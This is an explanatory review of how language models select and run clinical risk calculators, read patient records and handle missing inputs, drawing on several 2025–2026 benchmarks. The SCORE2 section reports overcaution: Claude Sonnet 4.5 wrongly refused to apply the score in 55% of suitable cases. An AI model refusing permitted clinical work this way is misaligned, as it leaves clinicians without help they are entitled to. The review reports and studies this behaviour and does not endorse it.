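*MedMCP-Calc* comes closer to hospital work. In one of its 118 scenarios, a doctor is seeing a patient with chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor wants to know how ill the patient is overall, how likely a coronary event is, whether to intervene early, and how risky the contrast dye would be for the kidneys. The request names no calculator, and the expected answer uses four: NEWS2, the HEART Pathway, GRACE and the Mehran score. The model has to search a database for the patient's data.

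Claude Opus 4.5 chose the most required calculators of the 23 models (66.7%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (65.6%) and GPT-5 (59.8%). Many of the others chose only 30 to 40%. This measure doesn't penalize unnecessary calculators, so it is more lenient than the selection score in *MedCalc-Pro*. However, GPT-5 drafted the expected sequence of calculators for each scenario before people reviewed it, and a doctor might reasonably prefer a different sequence. The strongest of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

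The models had more trouble calculating the right result than choosing the right calculator. Even Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct results for only 33.9% of the calculators it used. The models had a database, web search and a Python environment but no finished calculators, so they had to recall each rule or look it up, and they rarely looked it up. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.08 web searches and about four Python programs per scenario, while GPT-5 averaged 0.25 searches and 0.06 programs.

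Training can change this habit. *MedMCP-Calc* trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to plan a scenario, look up each calculator's rules and compute with code. The model's average number of searches per scenario rose from 0.02 to about eight, and the share of required calculators it chose rose from 20.0% to 57.0%, close to GPT-5's. Its share of correct results rose only from 3.1% to 15.0%, so looking up the rules was far from enough for a model of that size.

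### RiskAgent and its test questions

*RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a library of 387 ready-made calculators from MDCalc, all of which predict medical risks, so the model doesn't have to recall the rules itself. It splits the work among three roles, the Decider, the Executor and the Reviewer. A single model with 8 billion parameters is used for all three, with different instructions for each.

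1. A search program narrows the library to the calculators most relevant to the question.
2. The Decider chooses one of them.
3. The Executor reads the inputs from the patient's description and runs the calculator.
4. The Decider interprets the result and drafts an answer, which the Executor converts into a risk score or one of the answer options.
5. The Reviewer checks the whole process. If it finds a mistake, such as an unsuitable calculator or a misread input, it sends the work back with comments.

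The system answered 78.3% of questions about risk categories correctly and 76.3% of questions about numerical risks. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 50.7% and 38.4%, and o1 scored 56.3% and 58.8%. Adding the Reviewer raised the share of questions matched to the right calculator from 84.5% to 92.9% for risk categories and from 88.2% to 97.9% for numerical risks.

These results depend on where the questions came from. For each of the 387 calculators, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o pick input values at random and write 20 questions about categories and 20 about numbers. MDCalc's software supplied the answers. The team removed unsuitable questions and turned each of the remaining 12,352 into a multiple-choice question with three wrong options.

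Every question has a matching calculator in RiskAgent's library, and the correct answer is whatever that calculator returns. The test does show that a small model can find the right calculator among hundreds and operate it. The system's main weakness was reading the inputs, which it did correctly in only 68.0% of the category questions and 71.2% of the numerical ones. Some answers were right despite misread inputs, because a wrong input can leave a patient in the same risk band and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

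The test can't show whether the predicted risks are accurate, because the patients are invented and have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. It also can't show whether RiskAgent would recognise that no calculator fits, because every test case has one that does. The comparison with GPT-4o favours RiskAgent, which could run the calculator that produced the answer, while GPT-4o couldn't run it and had to guess its output.

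The same small model scored 27.3% on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark from outside the team that includes many calculations other than risk prediction. The model it was built from scored 16.4%, so this was an improvement, but it was far below the small model's results on the team's own test. With GPT-4o in place of the small model, RiskAgent scored 67.7%, compared with 46.1% for GPT-4o alone. The tools and the three roles helped both models, but most of the difference between 27.3% and 67.7% comes from the underlying model.

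### Calculators from 2,164 abstracts

MDCalc's staff choose and program its calculators by hand, which takes time and leaves many published scores without software. *AgentMD* tried to fill the gap by having language models turn medical abstracts into calculators. GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators from the articles flagged in screening. Each draft had a purpose, eligibility criteria, Python code, an interpretation of the results and the number of patients the score was based on. GPT-4 then checked the drafts against six criteria, such as whether the inputs matched those in the abstract, and kept the 2,164 that met all six.

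Three people examined 100 of these calculators, half of them the most cited and half chosen at random. The calculation was right in 87.6% and the interpretation in 89.0%, which is the basis for the claim of over 85% accuracy on quality checks. A clinician who picked a calculator from this sample would have about a one in eight chance of getting one with a calculation problem. If the whole collection is similar, roughly 270 of its calculators have such a problem.

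Not all of these problems are dangerous. The most common was that the calculator had no working Python function, which a clinician would notice immediately. A wrong weight or cut-off is harder to spot and affects every patient the calculator applies to, whereas a model that works out each answer afresh makes different mistakes at different times. The 91.6% pass rate came from tests that GPT-4 generated. It fell to 84.0% on a smaller set that people wrote to include patients close to a decision threshold, where precision matters most.

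A calculator here mostly counts as "right" if it matches the abstract. The system never read the full articles, where researchers usually explain exactly how to measure an input or which patients to exclude. Online versions could serve as a second check, but 96% of the randomly chosen calculators had none.

On a 350-question test of calculator choice, AgentMD with GPT-4 picked the intended calculator 82.3% of the time. It answered 87.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without the calculators. It therefore answered at least 5% of the questions correctly with a calculator other than the intended one. The questions have the same limitation as RiskAgent's, because the team generated them from its own calculators, and only from those that people had already found correct.

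### Mistakes in the code

Handwritten calculators contain mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 MedCalc-Bench calculators with their original publications, MDCalc or clinical guidelines, wrote tests for each, and found more than 20 errors. One was a typo in the code for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic diseases to predict death. The code looked for an input spelled "liver_diease", which did not exist, so every patient with liver disease got zero points for it without an error message.

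A similar mismatch between two names caused the program for APACHE II, an intensive-care score, to leave out the points for chronic illness. Since the benchmark used these programs to produce its expected answers, models that scored the patients correctly could be marked wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of GPT-5.2-Thinking's apparent errors to the answer key or scoring, and ten of those involved APACHE II.

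Other mistakes involved numbers. The calculator that converts opioid doses to morphine equivalents used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches, where current US guidance gives 2.4. It therefore counted a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour as about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60 mg. The Child-Pugh calculator for liver disease had two digits swapped in the molecular weight of bilirubin, which made unit conversions wrong by about 6%. The CURB-65 calculator for pneumonia gave a point for a blood urea nitrogen above 19 mg/dL instead of above 20, which affects only patients very close to the cut-off.

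The audit has weaknesses. One person carried it out with a lot of help from language models, and not everything on the list is a mistake. For example, the list includes an update of the MELD-Na liver score to MELD 3.0, but the old code may have implemented the old formula correctly. The audit also covers research software, so its error rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of MDCalc or a hospital's own calculators.

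Research code does get reused, however. Zhao and colleagues took the logic of 46 calculators in their library from MedCalc-Bench. If a tool and the answers used to test it both come from the same faulty program, they will match and the test will not detect the fault.

Written formulas are no more reliable. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, who were studying this problem, checked the 55 formula texts they had prepared for their models and found 28 wrong or incomplete. Ten could not produce the benchmark's expected answer. For four calculators of the "delta gap" and related measures of blood acidity, they had also used the formula for a simpler quantity, the anion gap. The team corrected the texts and repeated the affected experiments.

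### Old versions and competing conventions

A program can implement a formula correctly even if the formula is out of date or disputed. In a second audit, Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared the 55 calculators with current guidelines and research, and flagged 16. They describe the audit as preliminary because only one person carried it out.

| Concern | Calculators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline has replaced the formula | 4 | The US switched from MELD-Na to MELD 3.0 for allocating donor livers in July 2023 |
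| Guidelines differ between regions | 1 | CHA2DS2-VASc remains current in the US, but Europe has dropped the point for female sex |
| The formula is unreliable for some uses | 4 | The Friedewald formula for LDL cholesterol is invalid when triglycerides reach 400 mg/dL |
| Experts disagree about a number in the formula | 4 | Two factors are in use for correcting sodium when glucose is high |
| A newer version exists alongside the old one | 3 | A 2013 revision of the Caprini score for blood clots changed the weights of several items |

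The clearest problem is the four formulas that have been replaced. For the other twelve, the right version depends on the country, the patient or the purpose. If the 78-year-old woman had atrial fibrillation and no other risk factors, CHA2DS2-VASc would give her three points in the US, two for her age and one for being female. A European doctor following the 2024 guideline would give her two. Both scores are correct where they are used, so a calculator can't select the right one unless the country is an input.

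The disagreement about sodium partly explains one of the earlier errors. The model that miscalculated the sodium of the man with a diabetic foot used a factor of 0.016 instead of the Hillier equation's 0.024, but Katz proposed 0.016 in 1973 and many references still use it. The model's only plain mistake was failing to subtract 100 from the glucose level. Calculated correctly, the Katz version gives 127 + 0.016 × 427, or 133.8 mmol/L, which is slightly low, while the Hillier version gives 137.2, which is normal.

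Cockcroft-Gault has a similar problem with weight. The calculation for the 78-year-old woman used her actual weight of 60 kg, but some versions use an "ideal" weight based on height, because fat tissue produces little creatinine. The usual formula for ideal weight, named after Devine, is:

ideal weight for a woman (kg) = 45.5 + 2.3 × (height in inches − 60)

The woman is 155 cm tall, or about 61 inches, so her ideal weight is about 47.9 kg. Her adjusted weight is her ideal weight plus 40% of the difference between her actual and ideal weights. Her age, sex and creatinine stay the same, but the result depends on which weight the calculator uses.

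| Weight | Kilograms | Creatinine clearance (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 60.0 | 31.4 |
| Adjusted | 52.7 | 27.6 |
| Ideal | 47.9 | 25.0 |

Two of the three conventions put her below 30 mL/min, and there is no consensus on which weight to use. In MedCalc-Bench, the choice depends on body mass index, and hers is 24.97, at the top of the normal range. A worked example from Krohn-Grimberghe shows that the benchmark uses the lower of actual and ideal weight for a patient of normal weight, so its calculator would return 25 mL/min for her.

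The Devine formula for ideal weight has little science behind it. Its constants don't come from data, according to the audit, and it is inaccurate for very short and very tall people. The 40% in the adjusted weight is a convention from the dosing of one group of antibiotics. For a drug with a limit of 30 mL/min, the most defensible choice is probably the weight used in the studies behind that limit. A calculator that serves all drugs can't select that weight unless someone programs in which one each drug's studies used.

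Fixed calculators at least apply one convention consistently, and they are easier to update. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model trained on calculator rules may need more training when a rule changes, while a stored program needs only an edit. But someone has to notice the change. Zhong and colleagues' system reuses a stored specification whenever it has one, so it would keep applying an old rule until somebody replaced it.

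### When a correct score predicts badly

Even the current version of a formula, correctly programmed, may not suit the patient. A risk score summarises what happened to a particular group of people at a particular time, and it can lose accuracy in two ways. It may lose discrimination, so that patients with high scores no longer do worse than those with low ones. Or it may still rank patients correctly but predict risks that are too high or too low, which is a loss of calibration.

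Calibration is more fragile than discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Suppose a score predicts a 50% risk of death, or odds of one to one. If better treatment has since halved everyone's odds of dying, the true risk is about 33%. The score still ranks patients correctly, so a test of ranking alone won't detect the problem. But the score now overestimates the risk, and a doctor who treats everyone above 40% will treat this patient unnecessarily.

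Clinical scores can become outdated. The Charlson index's original weights date from 1987. In 2011, Quan and colleagues recalculated them using hospital data from six countries, changed several, and removed peptic ulcer disease. Ulcers had presumably become less dangerous as treatment improved. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that the original weights are still widely used, so many calculators still give patients a point for an ulcer. Similarly, APACHE II dates from 1985, and in 2006 APACHE IV's developers re-estimated the risk of death using data from more recent intensive-care patients. No guideline has withdrawn APACHE II.

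A formula can also fail when researchers test it on a large new group of patients. Much of the calcium in blood is attached to the protein albumin, and only the free part is active. When albumin is low, a total calcium measurement can look low even if the free calcium is normal. A common correction, which goes back to a 1973 paper, is:

corrected calcium (mg/dL) = measured calcium + 0.8 × (4.0 − albumin in g/dL)

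A patient with a calcium of 8.0 mg/dL and an albumin of 2.5 g/dL has a corrected calcium of 9.2 mg/dL, which moves the result from low to normal. Desgagnés and colleagues (2025), cited in the same audit, checked this kind of correction in 22,658 patients in Alberta, Canada, whose free calcium had also been measured directly. The corrected value put patients in the right category (low, normal or high) 63.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the uncorrected value. The correction performed worst when albumin was below 3.0 g/dL, when doctors most want to use it.

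A language model that called this calculator would have used a well-known formula for its intended purpose and reported the result accurately. On average, the uncorrected number would still have served the patient better. This would not count as an error on any of the selection tests, because their expected answers also come from the calculators.

Less famous scores may have no such study. *AgentMD*'s screening looked for articles that describe a new score, so many of its calculators probably come from the paper that first derived them, perhaps without external validation. *AgentMD* does report a rough test against real outcomes, using the records of 9,822 hospital admissions. Of 604 calculators that applied to at least one patient who died in hospital, 113 helped to predict those deaths better than GPT-4 did on its own. The test isn't entirely fair, because many of the scores were meant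 to predict something else and the ranking of patients also relied on a language model's ratings of how severe and urgent each risk was.

A system should also check that the patient resembles the people a score was made for. The same team applied 16 common emergency calculators to 698 real notes from Yale. For each calculator, two physicians reviewed the five patients with the highest risk, 80 patient-calculator pairs in all. They judged the patient eligible in 80.6% of their ratings, ineligible in 10.6% and partly eligible in the rest. Among the eligible and partly eligible pairs, they rated the calculation fully correct in 52.3% of ratings and partly correct in another 28.5%. The HEART score and a rule for neck injuries did worst, because the system made wrong assumptions about information missing from the notes.

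Eligibility is also a matter of degree. The 78-year-old woman does not resemble the men whose data were used to derive the Cockcroft-Gault equation, yet her dose still depends on it. A model that refused to use the equation for her would not help with the dose. A more useful reply would give the result of 31 mL/min, state which weight was used, and add that her ideal weight gives 25 mL/min.

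## Reading the inputs from the patient's record

A calculator with the right formula still returns a wrong answer if it gets the wrong inputs. It cannot detect that the weight a model extracted is out of date, or that the heart attack in a note happened to the patient's father.

### Plausible misreadings

The 78-year-old woman's creatinine clearance is 31 mL/min, based on a weight of 60 kg and a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Her record could mislead a model in several ways.

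| Problem | In the record | What the model passes on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Weight 132 lb | 132 kg | Clearance of 69 mL/min instead of 31 |
| Old value | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL last year, 1.4 today | 1.1 mg/dL | Clearance of 40 mL/min instead of 31 |
| Missed negation | "No history of stroke" | Previous stroke | Two points too many on CHA2DS2-VASc |
| Diagnosis implied by a drug | Insulin on the drug list, no mention of diabetes | No diabetes | One point too few on CHA2DS2-VASc |

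None of these mistakes would stop the program, so some systems check the inputs first. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a calculator system in which unit and plausibility checks flag suspicious values and the model then rereads the note. Such a check would catch a creatinine of 124 mg/dL, which is far higher than doctors ever see. It would probably miss a wrong weight of 132 kg or a wrong creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, because many patients have those values.

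Diagnoses implied by drugs are harder to extract, since even experts may disagree about them. Zhong and colleagues describe a 47-year-old man in the emergency department with diabetes, hypertension, a normal ECG, a slightly suspicious history and a troponin over three times the limit. He takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The benchmark counts high cholesterol as his third risk factor, which makes his HEART score 5. The extraction model reported no high cholesterol, so the program counted two risk factors and returned 4. Both scores are in the intermediate band.

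It is debatable whether the model was wrong. Doctors often prescribe statins to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level, so the drug doesn't prove the diagnosis. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a study of missing inputs, accepts either "present" or "unknown" when only a drug points to a condition.

### How well models find a value

Models rarely miss a value that is clearly written down. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked 600 scores on dementia-care scales that a mid-sized open model had extracted from real notes, and found 589 correct (98.17%). One type of error was mixing up results from different dates. Models are less reliable with conditions described in words. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, they did well on diabetes and obesity but worse on pain and family history. The difficulties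 included working out which words in a sentence a "no" applies to, and telling a confirmed condition from one that the patient denies or the doctor only suspects.

The wording of a note also affects how accurately models read it. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models questions about the vital signs of 200 US emergency patients, with up to 50 sets of readings each. They wrote the readings as a structured list, in a fixed sentence for every reading, and in the phrasing of real patient notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one large and one small model.

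| Task | GPT-5, list | GPT-5, note style | Qwen3-8B, list | Qwen3-8B, note style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value at a given time | 100 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 90.4 |
| Find when a value was highest or lowest, or first crossed a limit | 86.7 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| Count the readings that meet a condition | 78.6 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 60.2 |

Some calculators need a value chosen from several readings. APACHE II, for example, uses the worst readings from a patient's first day in intensive care. A model can read every blood pressure correctly and still pick the wrong one as the lowest. A safer design would have the model list all the readings and use code to choose among them.

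Nguyen and colleagues found mistakes in four of the 100 note-style texts they checked by hand, so faulty notes could explain drops of a few points in the table, but not drops of 10 points or more. In a follow-up test on the counting task, most of the extra errors came from abbreviations and missing units, while punctuation and the order of the readings had little effect. When "BP 120/70 mmHg" is shortened to "120/70", the model loses both the label and the unit that identify the numbers as a blood pressure.

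### Many inputs, many chances to fail

Even a low error rate per input can spoil many answers. In the system that Zhong and colleagues built, the extraction model matched the expected value for 97.47% of inputs, yet only 86.73% of the final answers were right. The 55 calculators need 328 inputs in total, or about six each. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is:

0.9747^6 ≈ 0.86

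This nearly matches the accuracy of the final answers, but partly by coincidence. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a misread input. In the other 66, the inputs were right, and the error came from the stored program or how it formatted the result. One program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

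Misread inputs therefore made about 7% of the answers wrong, half of what the simple calculation predicts. With 20 test cases per calculator, the model read about 6,560 inputs and got roughly 166 of them wrong. Some of those errors probably occurred together in the same note, and others were too small to change the answer.

The misread inputs were concentrated in a few calculators that depend on symptoms and medical history, including HEART, the Charlson index and the Wells score for blood clots in the lungs. Clear instructions improved final accuracy, which fell from 86.73% to 79.18% when the researchers removed the description of each input and the worked examples from the prompt. Using the same model without its special training lowered it by only three points.

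Scores with many items are especially vulnerable to errors in reading the record. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two scores for the risk of blood clots on the records of 200 patients from 20 Chinese hospitals. The Padua score has 11 items, and the version of the Caprini score it used has 38. With instructions written by specialists, the model's agreement with experts on single items averaged 0.97 for both scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the final risk band was 0.92 for Padua but only 0.73 for Caprini.

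The average for single items also makes the Caprini results look better than they are. Nine of the 38 items applied to none of the 200 patients, so a model could get them right by always answering no. Items about bed rest were much harder. The model missed 20 of the 36 patients who met the item for medical patients on bed rest, and wrongly recorded 20 patients as confined to bed for more than 72 hours. In one case, the model inferred bed rest from "elevation of the affected limb" and "limb dressing", although the record did not mention the patient's activity.

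### Reading separated from calculating

A wrong risk category can come from a misread note, a miscalculation or a misapplied threshold. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately for SCORE2. This European calculator estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol values. The ESC guideline then sorts patients into three risk categories, using cut-offs that vary by age. Some patients, such as those who already have heart disease, are assigned a category without a calculation.

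A cardiologist wrote 30 short outpatient notes, and 11 models read each one in Portuguese and in English. Each model had to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the risk and choose a category. The prompt did not contain the formula or the cut-offs.

The models extracted the six SCORE2 inputs almost perfectly, with F1 scores, which fall when a model misses or invents facts, of 0.98 to 0.99. They did worse at assigning the risk category. Their agreement with a panel of three cardiologists, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.40 to 0.69. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and an error of two categories counts more than an error of one. Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

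The researchers then took the 20 notes for which SCORE2 was appropriate and put each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet with the published formula and cut-offs. Agreement on those notes had ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 across the models, and it rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. GPT-5 Nano improved from 0.15 to 0.87. The extracted values hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the steps after extraction. Some models had also chosen a risk category that didn't match their own risk estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its estimate in only 37.5% of outputs, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.

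The spreadsheet also corrected wrong refusals to use SCORE2, because it applied the formula to all 20 patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused in 55% of its outputs for these patients. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 had never refused, and their agreement still rose by 0.35 and 0.60, so the calculation and the cut-offs must explain their gains. The comparison left out the ten patients who needed a different rule, so it doesn't test whether code would help when a model uses SCORE2 for a patient it doesn't suit, though most models rarely made that mistake.

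Eight doctors classified the same notes, and their pooled agreement with the panel was 0.52. Individual doctors ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, so doing better than the average doctor is a low standard on this task. However, no doctor made an error of two categories, while six of the models did.

The notes were 100 to 200 words long and written to include most of the inputs, so they were much easier to read than a hospital record. The models had more trouble with "risk modifiers" such as obesity or sleep apnoea, where their F1 scores were 0.58 to 0.82. The study is therefore weak evidence that models can read real records, though it is strong evidence that code improves the calculation.

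### Real records and the doctors who wrote them

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used real records from a German heart centre, covering 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The scores for the patients with atrial fibrillation were CHA2DS2-VASc and HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of serious bleeding. The valve patients were scored with EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying from heart surgery.

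Two cardiologists scored every patient from the documents without seeing the treating doctors' scores, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared four sources of scores with this expert standard:

- The treating physicians had written their own scores in the records during normal care. The researchers removed these before the models read the documents.
- Models working alone received the documents and had to produce the whole score.
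- Models with retrieval answered a separate question about each item, with passages from the medical literature to help them. Code then calculated the score.
- The pipeline also asked about each item separately and calculated the score in code, but experts had written detailed instructions for finding each item.

Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took part in all three model set-ups. The researchers measured agreement on risk categories with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often two sources disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

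α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. Suppose experts rate 90 of 100 patients high-risk and 10 low-risk, while a system rates all 100 high-risk. The two disagree on 10% of patients. Of the 200 ratings, 190 are "high" and 10 are "low", so two ratings picked at random would differ about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 10/9.5, or about −0.05, even though the system matched the experts on 90 patients, because alpha discounts agreement that a system could reach by always choosing the common category.

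| Source of the scores | Average agreement with experts (alpha) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Models with retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Models alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The last column is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. It averages points on two scores with percentages on the third, so it is useful mainly for ranking.

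Models alone and treating physicians had nearly the same agreement, but the models made much larger errors. Most of the large errors were on EuroSCORE II, which uses a logistic formula. For five of the six models, the EuroSCORE II result followed from the model's own list of items in at most 15.8% of cases, compared with more than 97% for CHA2DS2-VASc, which only requires adding up points.

Retrieval and the pipeline both calculated the score in code, so Roeschl and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.39 and 0.78 to how well the models read the items. HAS-BLED, for example, gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160 mmHg. Models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled, because "hypertension" usually means the diagnosis. The expert instructions included such definitions. They also told the model to check other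 data, such as the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, for diabetes that the letter didn't mention.

Even with these instructions, the models got an average of 95.0% of the EuroSCORE II items right, compared with 99.3% for HAS-BLED. If each of EuroSCORE II's 18 inputs had a 95% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 18 would be right for only about 40% of patients. One of the hardest items was how much breathlessness limits the patient's daily life, which the experts also disagreed about most.

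*AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, a study of 231 patients, reached a different conclusion about EuroSCORE II. The average error was lower when a language model calculated the score than when an algorithm did. This may be because the algorithm had to use whatever inputs it received, while a language model can partly make up for a missing or misread item from the rest of the text. If so, exact calculation is an advantage only when the inputs are extracted accurately enough.

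The treating physicians' alpha of 0.31 needs careful interpretation because it is an average over three scores. They had recorded a HAS-BLED score for only 20.1% of the atrial fibrillation patients, or about 36 people, and alpha for those scores was −0.06. Alpha for the other two scores must therefore average about 0.5. Physicians may also have copied scores from earlier visits or worked in a hurry. The study compares the pipeline with what they recorded in routine care, and they might do much better if asked to calculate carefully.

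The gap may still matter for patients. Among 142 people with atrial fibrillation who had a CHA2DS2-VASc score from a doctor, the pipeline running on DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 who, contrary to the doctors' assessment, should have been offered a blood thinner under the guideline. It also flagged two who might not need one and missed two who did need one.

The study was retrospective, so the results were not used in care, and we don't know whether using them would have helped patients. The atrial fibrillation records were letters written after treatment, when most facts were known. A system used at admission would have less information. Staff also corrected scanning errors that affected relevant facts. All the patients came from one hospital, and the instructions may suit the way its doctors write, so the pipeline's agreement could be lower at another hospital.

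The experts also followed a convention that affects every figure in the table. When a laboratory value was missing, they assumed it was normal.

### When the record leaves something out

Information is often missing from real records, and reading them more accurately can't recover it. Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, gave 17 models the diagnosis lists of 200 patients at a Swiss orthopaedic hospital. The best model matched the expert consensus exactly for 78.5% of patients, while pairs of experts matched each other for 84% to 89%. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements of the two leading models, they found few arithmetic mistakes. In 22% to 32% of the disputed cases, the list was too incomplete for anyone to give a definite score. For example, a list might mention kidney disease without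 its stage, but only moderate or severe disease earns points.

Accuracy was also much lower for sicker patients, for whom a risk score matters most. The two leading models scored 98% to 100% on the healthiest quarter of patients and 34% to 56% on the sickest quarter, whose longer lists leave more room for ambiguity.

A missing input doesn't always matter. CHADS2, an older version of CHA2DS2-VASc, marks patients as high risk from 2 points. Someone with a previous stroke already has 2, so a missing blood pressure history can't change the category. Someone whose only known risk factor is diabetes has 1 point, so if the record doesn't mention strokes, which add 2, the category is still open. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines this using the threshold T and the lowest and highest scores still possible, S_min and S_max. The category is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max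 < T, and open if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 16 scores. Each model was tested only on scores it could explain correctly, so its errors did not come from ignorance of the rules. The models were almost always right when they had all the information. When missing information left the answer open, models prompted to reason step by step recognised this in only 36% to 73% of cases. In 81.6% of the wrong answers under this prompt, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item.

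Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped only partly. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 73% to 86% on open cases but fell from 81% to 62% on incomplete cases that were settled. It became more cautious overall but no better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Models also had to choose whether to answer in the SCORE2 study, where two notes didn't say whether the patient smoked. GPT-5 declined to classify those patients in either language, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error.

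### Score bounds and when to ask

Comparing S_min and S_max with a threshold is simple arithmetic, so a program can do it. Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician in Chile, built a system that leaves only the reading to the language model. The model marks each input as present (with a value where there is one), explicitly absent, or unknown. For example, leg swelling is absent if the note contains "no leg swelling" and unknown if the note doesn't mention the legs. The model also has to quote the words it relied on, and the code changes the input to unknown if that quote isn't in the note.

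The code then computes every score that is still possible and takes the lowest and highest as the score's bounds. If all the possible scores fall in one decision category, the system reports that category without requesting more inputs. Otherwise, it prompts the clinician for an unknown input that could change the category for at least one combination of values of the other unknowns. After each answer, it recalculates the bounds.

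Suppose a patient has 2 documented HEART points and the troponin result is unknown. Troponin is worth 0 to 2 points, so the total could be from 2 to 4. A total of 2 or 3 is low risk and 4 is moderate, so the system asks for the troponin. If the patient had 0 documented points, the total would be at most 2, which is still low risk, so the system would not ask. Smoking doesn't change the score of a patient with known arterial disease, because he already has the full 2 points for risk factors.

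The same method works for equations. If the 78-year-old woman's weight is between 55 and 60 kg, the code runs Cockcroft-Gault for both weights and gets 28.8 and 31.4 mL/min. The limit of 30 lies between these results, so the system would ask someone to weigh her. If the range were 60 to 65 kg, both results would be above 30 and the system could answer straight away.

### Testing the rule on 1,200 invented patients

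Vera Zúñiga compared this method with several others on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators, including HEART, Cockcroft-Gault and the pneumonia score CURB-65. For each patient, a program chose the true values and hid about 30% of them, and a language model wrote a note from the rest. Half the notes left the category open by design. Some also contained traps such as unusual units, readings from an earlier visit, negations and conditions implied only by a drug. A simulated clinician answered the systems' questions.

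One alternative asked about every missing input. Another treated missing inputs as normal, as MedCalc-Bench does. A third, an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5, read the note itself and decided when to ask a question, run the calculator or answer. The other methods used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to read the notes. Under-triage means putting a patient in too low a risk category.

| Clinician | Measure | Ask everything | Score bounds | Agent | Missing = normal |
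|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Right category (%) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Perfect | Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Perfect | Questions that could not matter (%) | 48.1 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Perfect | Answered while the category was open (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 40.0 |
| Perfect | Under-triage (%) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Unreliable | Right category (%) | 87.0 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 88.0 |
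| Unreliable | Answered while the category was open (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 38.7 |
| Unreliable | Under-triage (%) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.4 |

Treating missing values as normal under-triaged 8.5% of the patients, or about 100 people, while the bounds method under-triaged about one. The bounds method was as accurate as asking about everything and needed half as many questions.

The 8.5% depends partly on how much information the notes leave out. In a separate test with no reading errors, Vera Zúñiga varied the share of missing inputs and let open cases occur at their natural rate. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category in 96.4% of cases when 10% of inputs were missing, and in 82.4% when half were missing.

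With the unreliable clinician, who sometimes answered wrongly or didn't know, treating missing values as normal had the highest accuracy, because the study counts declining to answer as a mistake and this method rarely asks the clinician anything, so it rarely has to decline. Its answers were right only 89% to 91% of the time, compared with about 97% for the bounds method. If the bounds method falls back on the highest possible risk category instead of declining, it overestimates the risk of 10% to 13% of patients under these conditions. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but could lead to unnecessary tests or hospital stays.

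The agent matched the bounds method when the clinician was perfect, and it did better on messy notes full of abbreviations, typos and copied text, with 99.8% against 98.6%. With the unreliable clinician it did worse, and it sometimes answered before the category was settled. But the agent also used a much stronger model than the one that read the notes for the bounds method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Vera Zúñiga did not test the bounds method with Opus 5.5 as the reader. With perfect reading, the bounds method reached 99.8% on the ordinary notes, so a better reader might close the gap on messy ones too.

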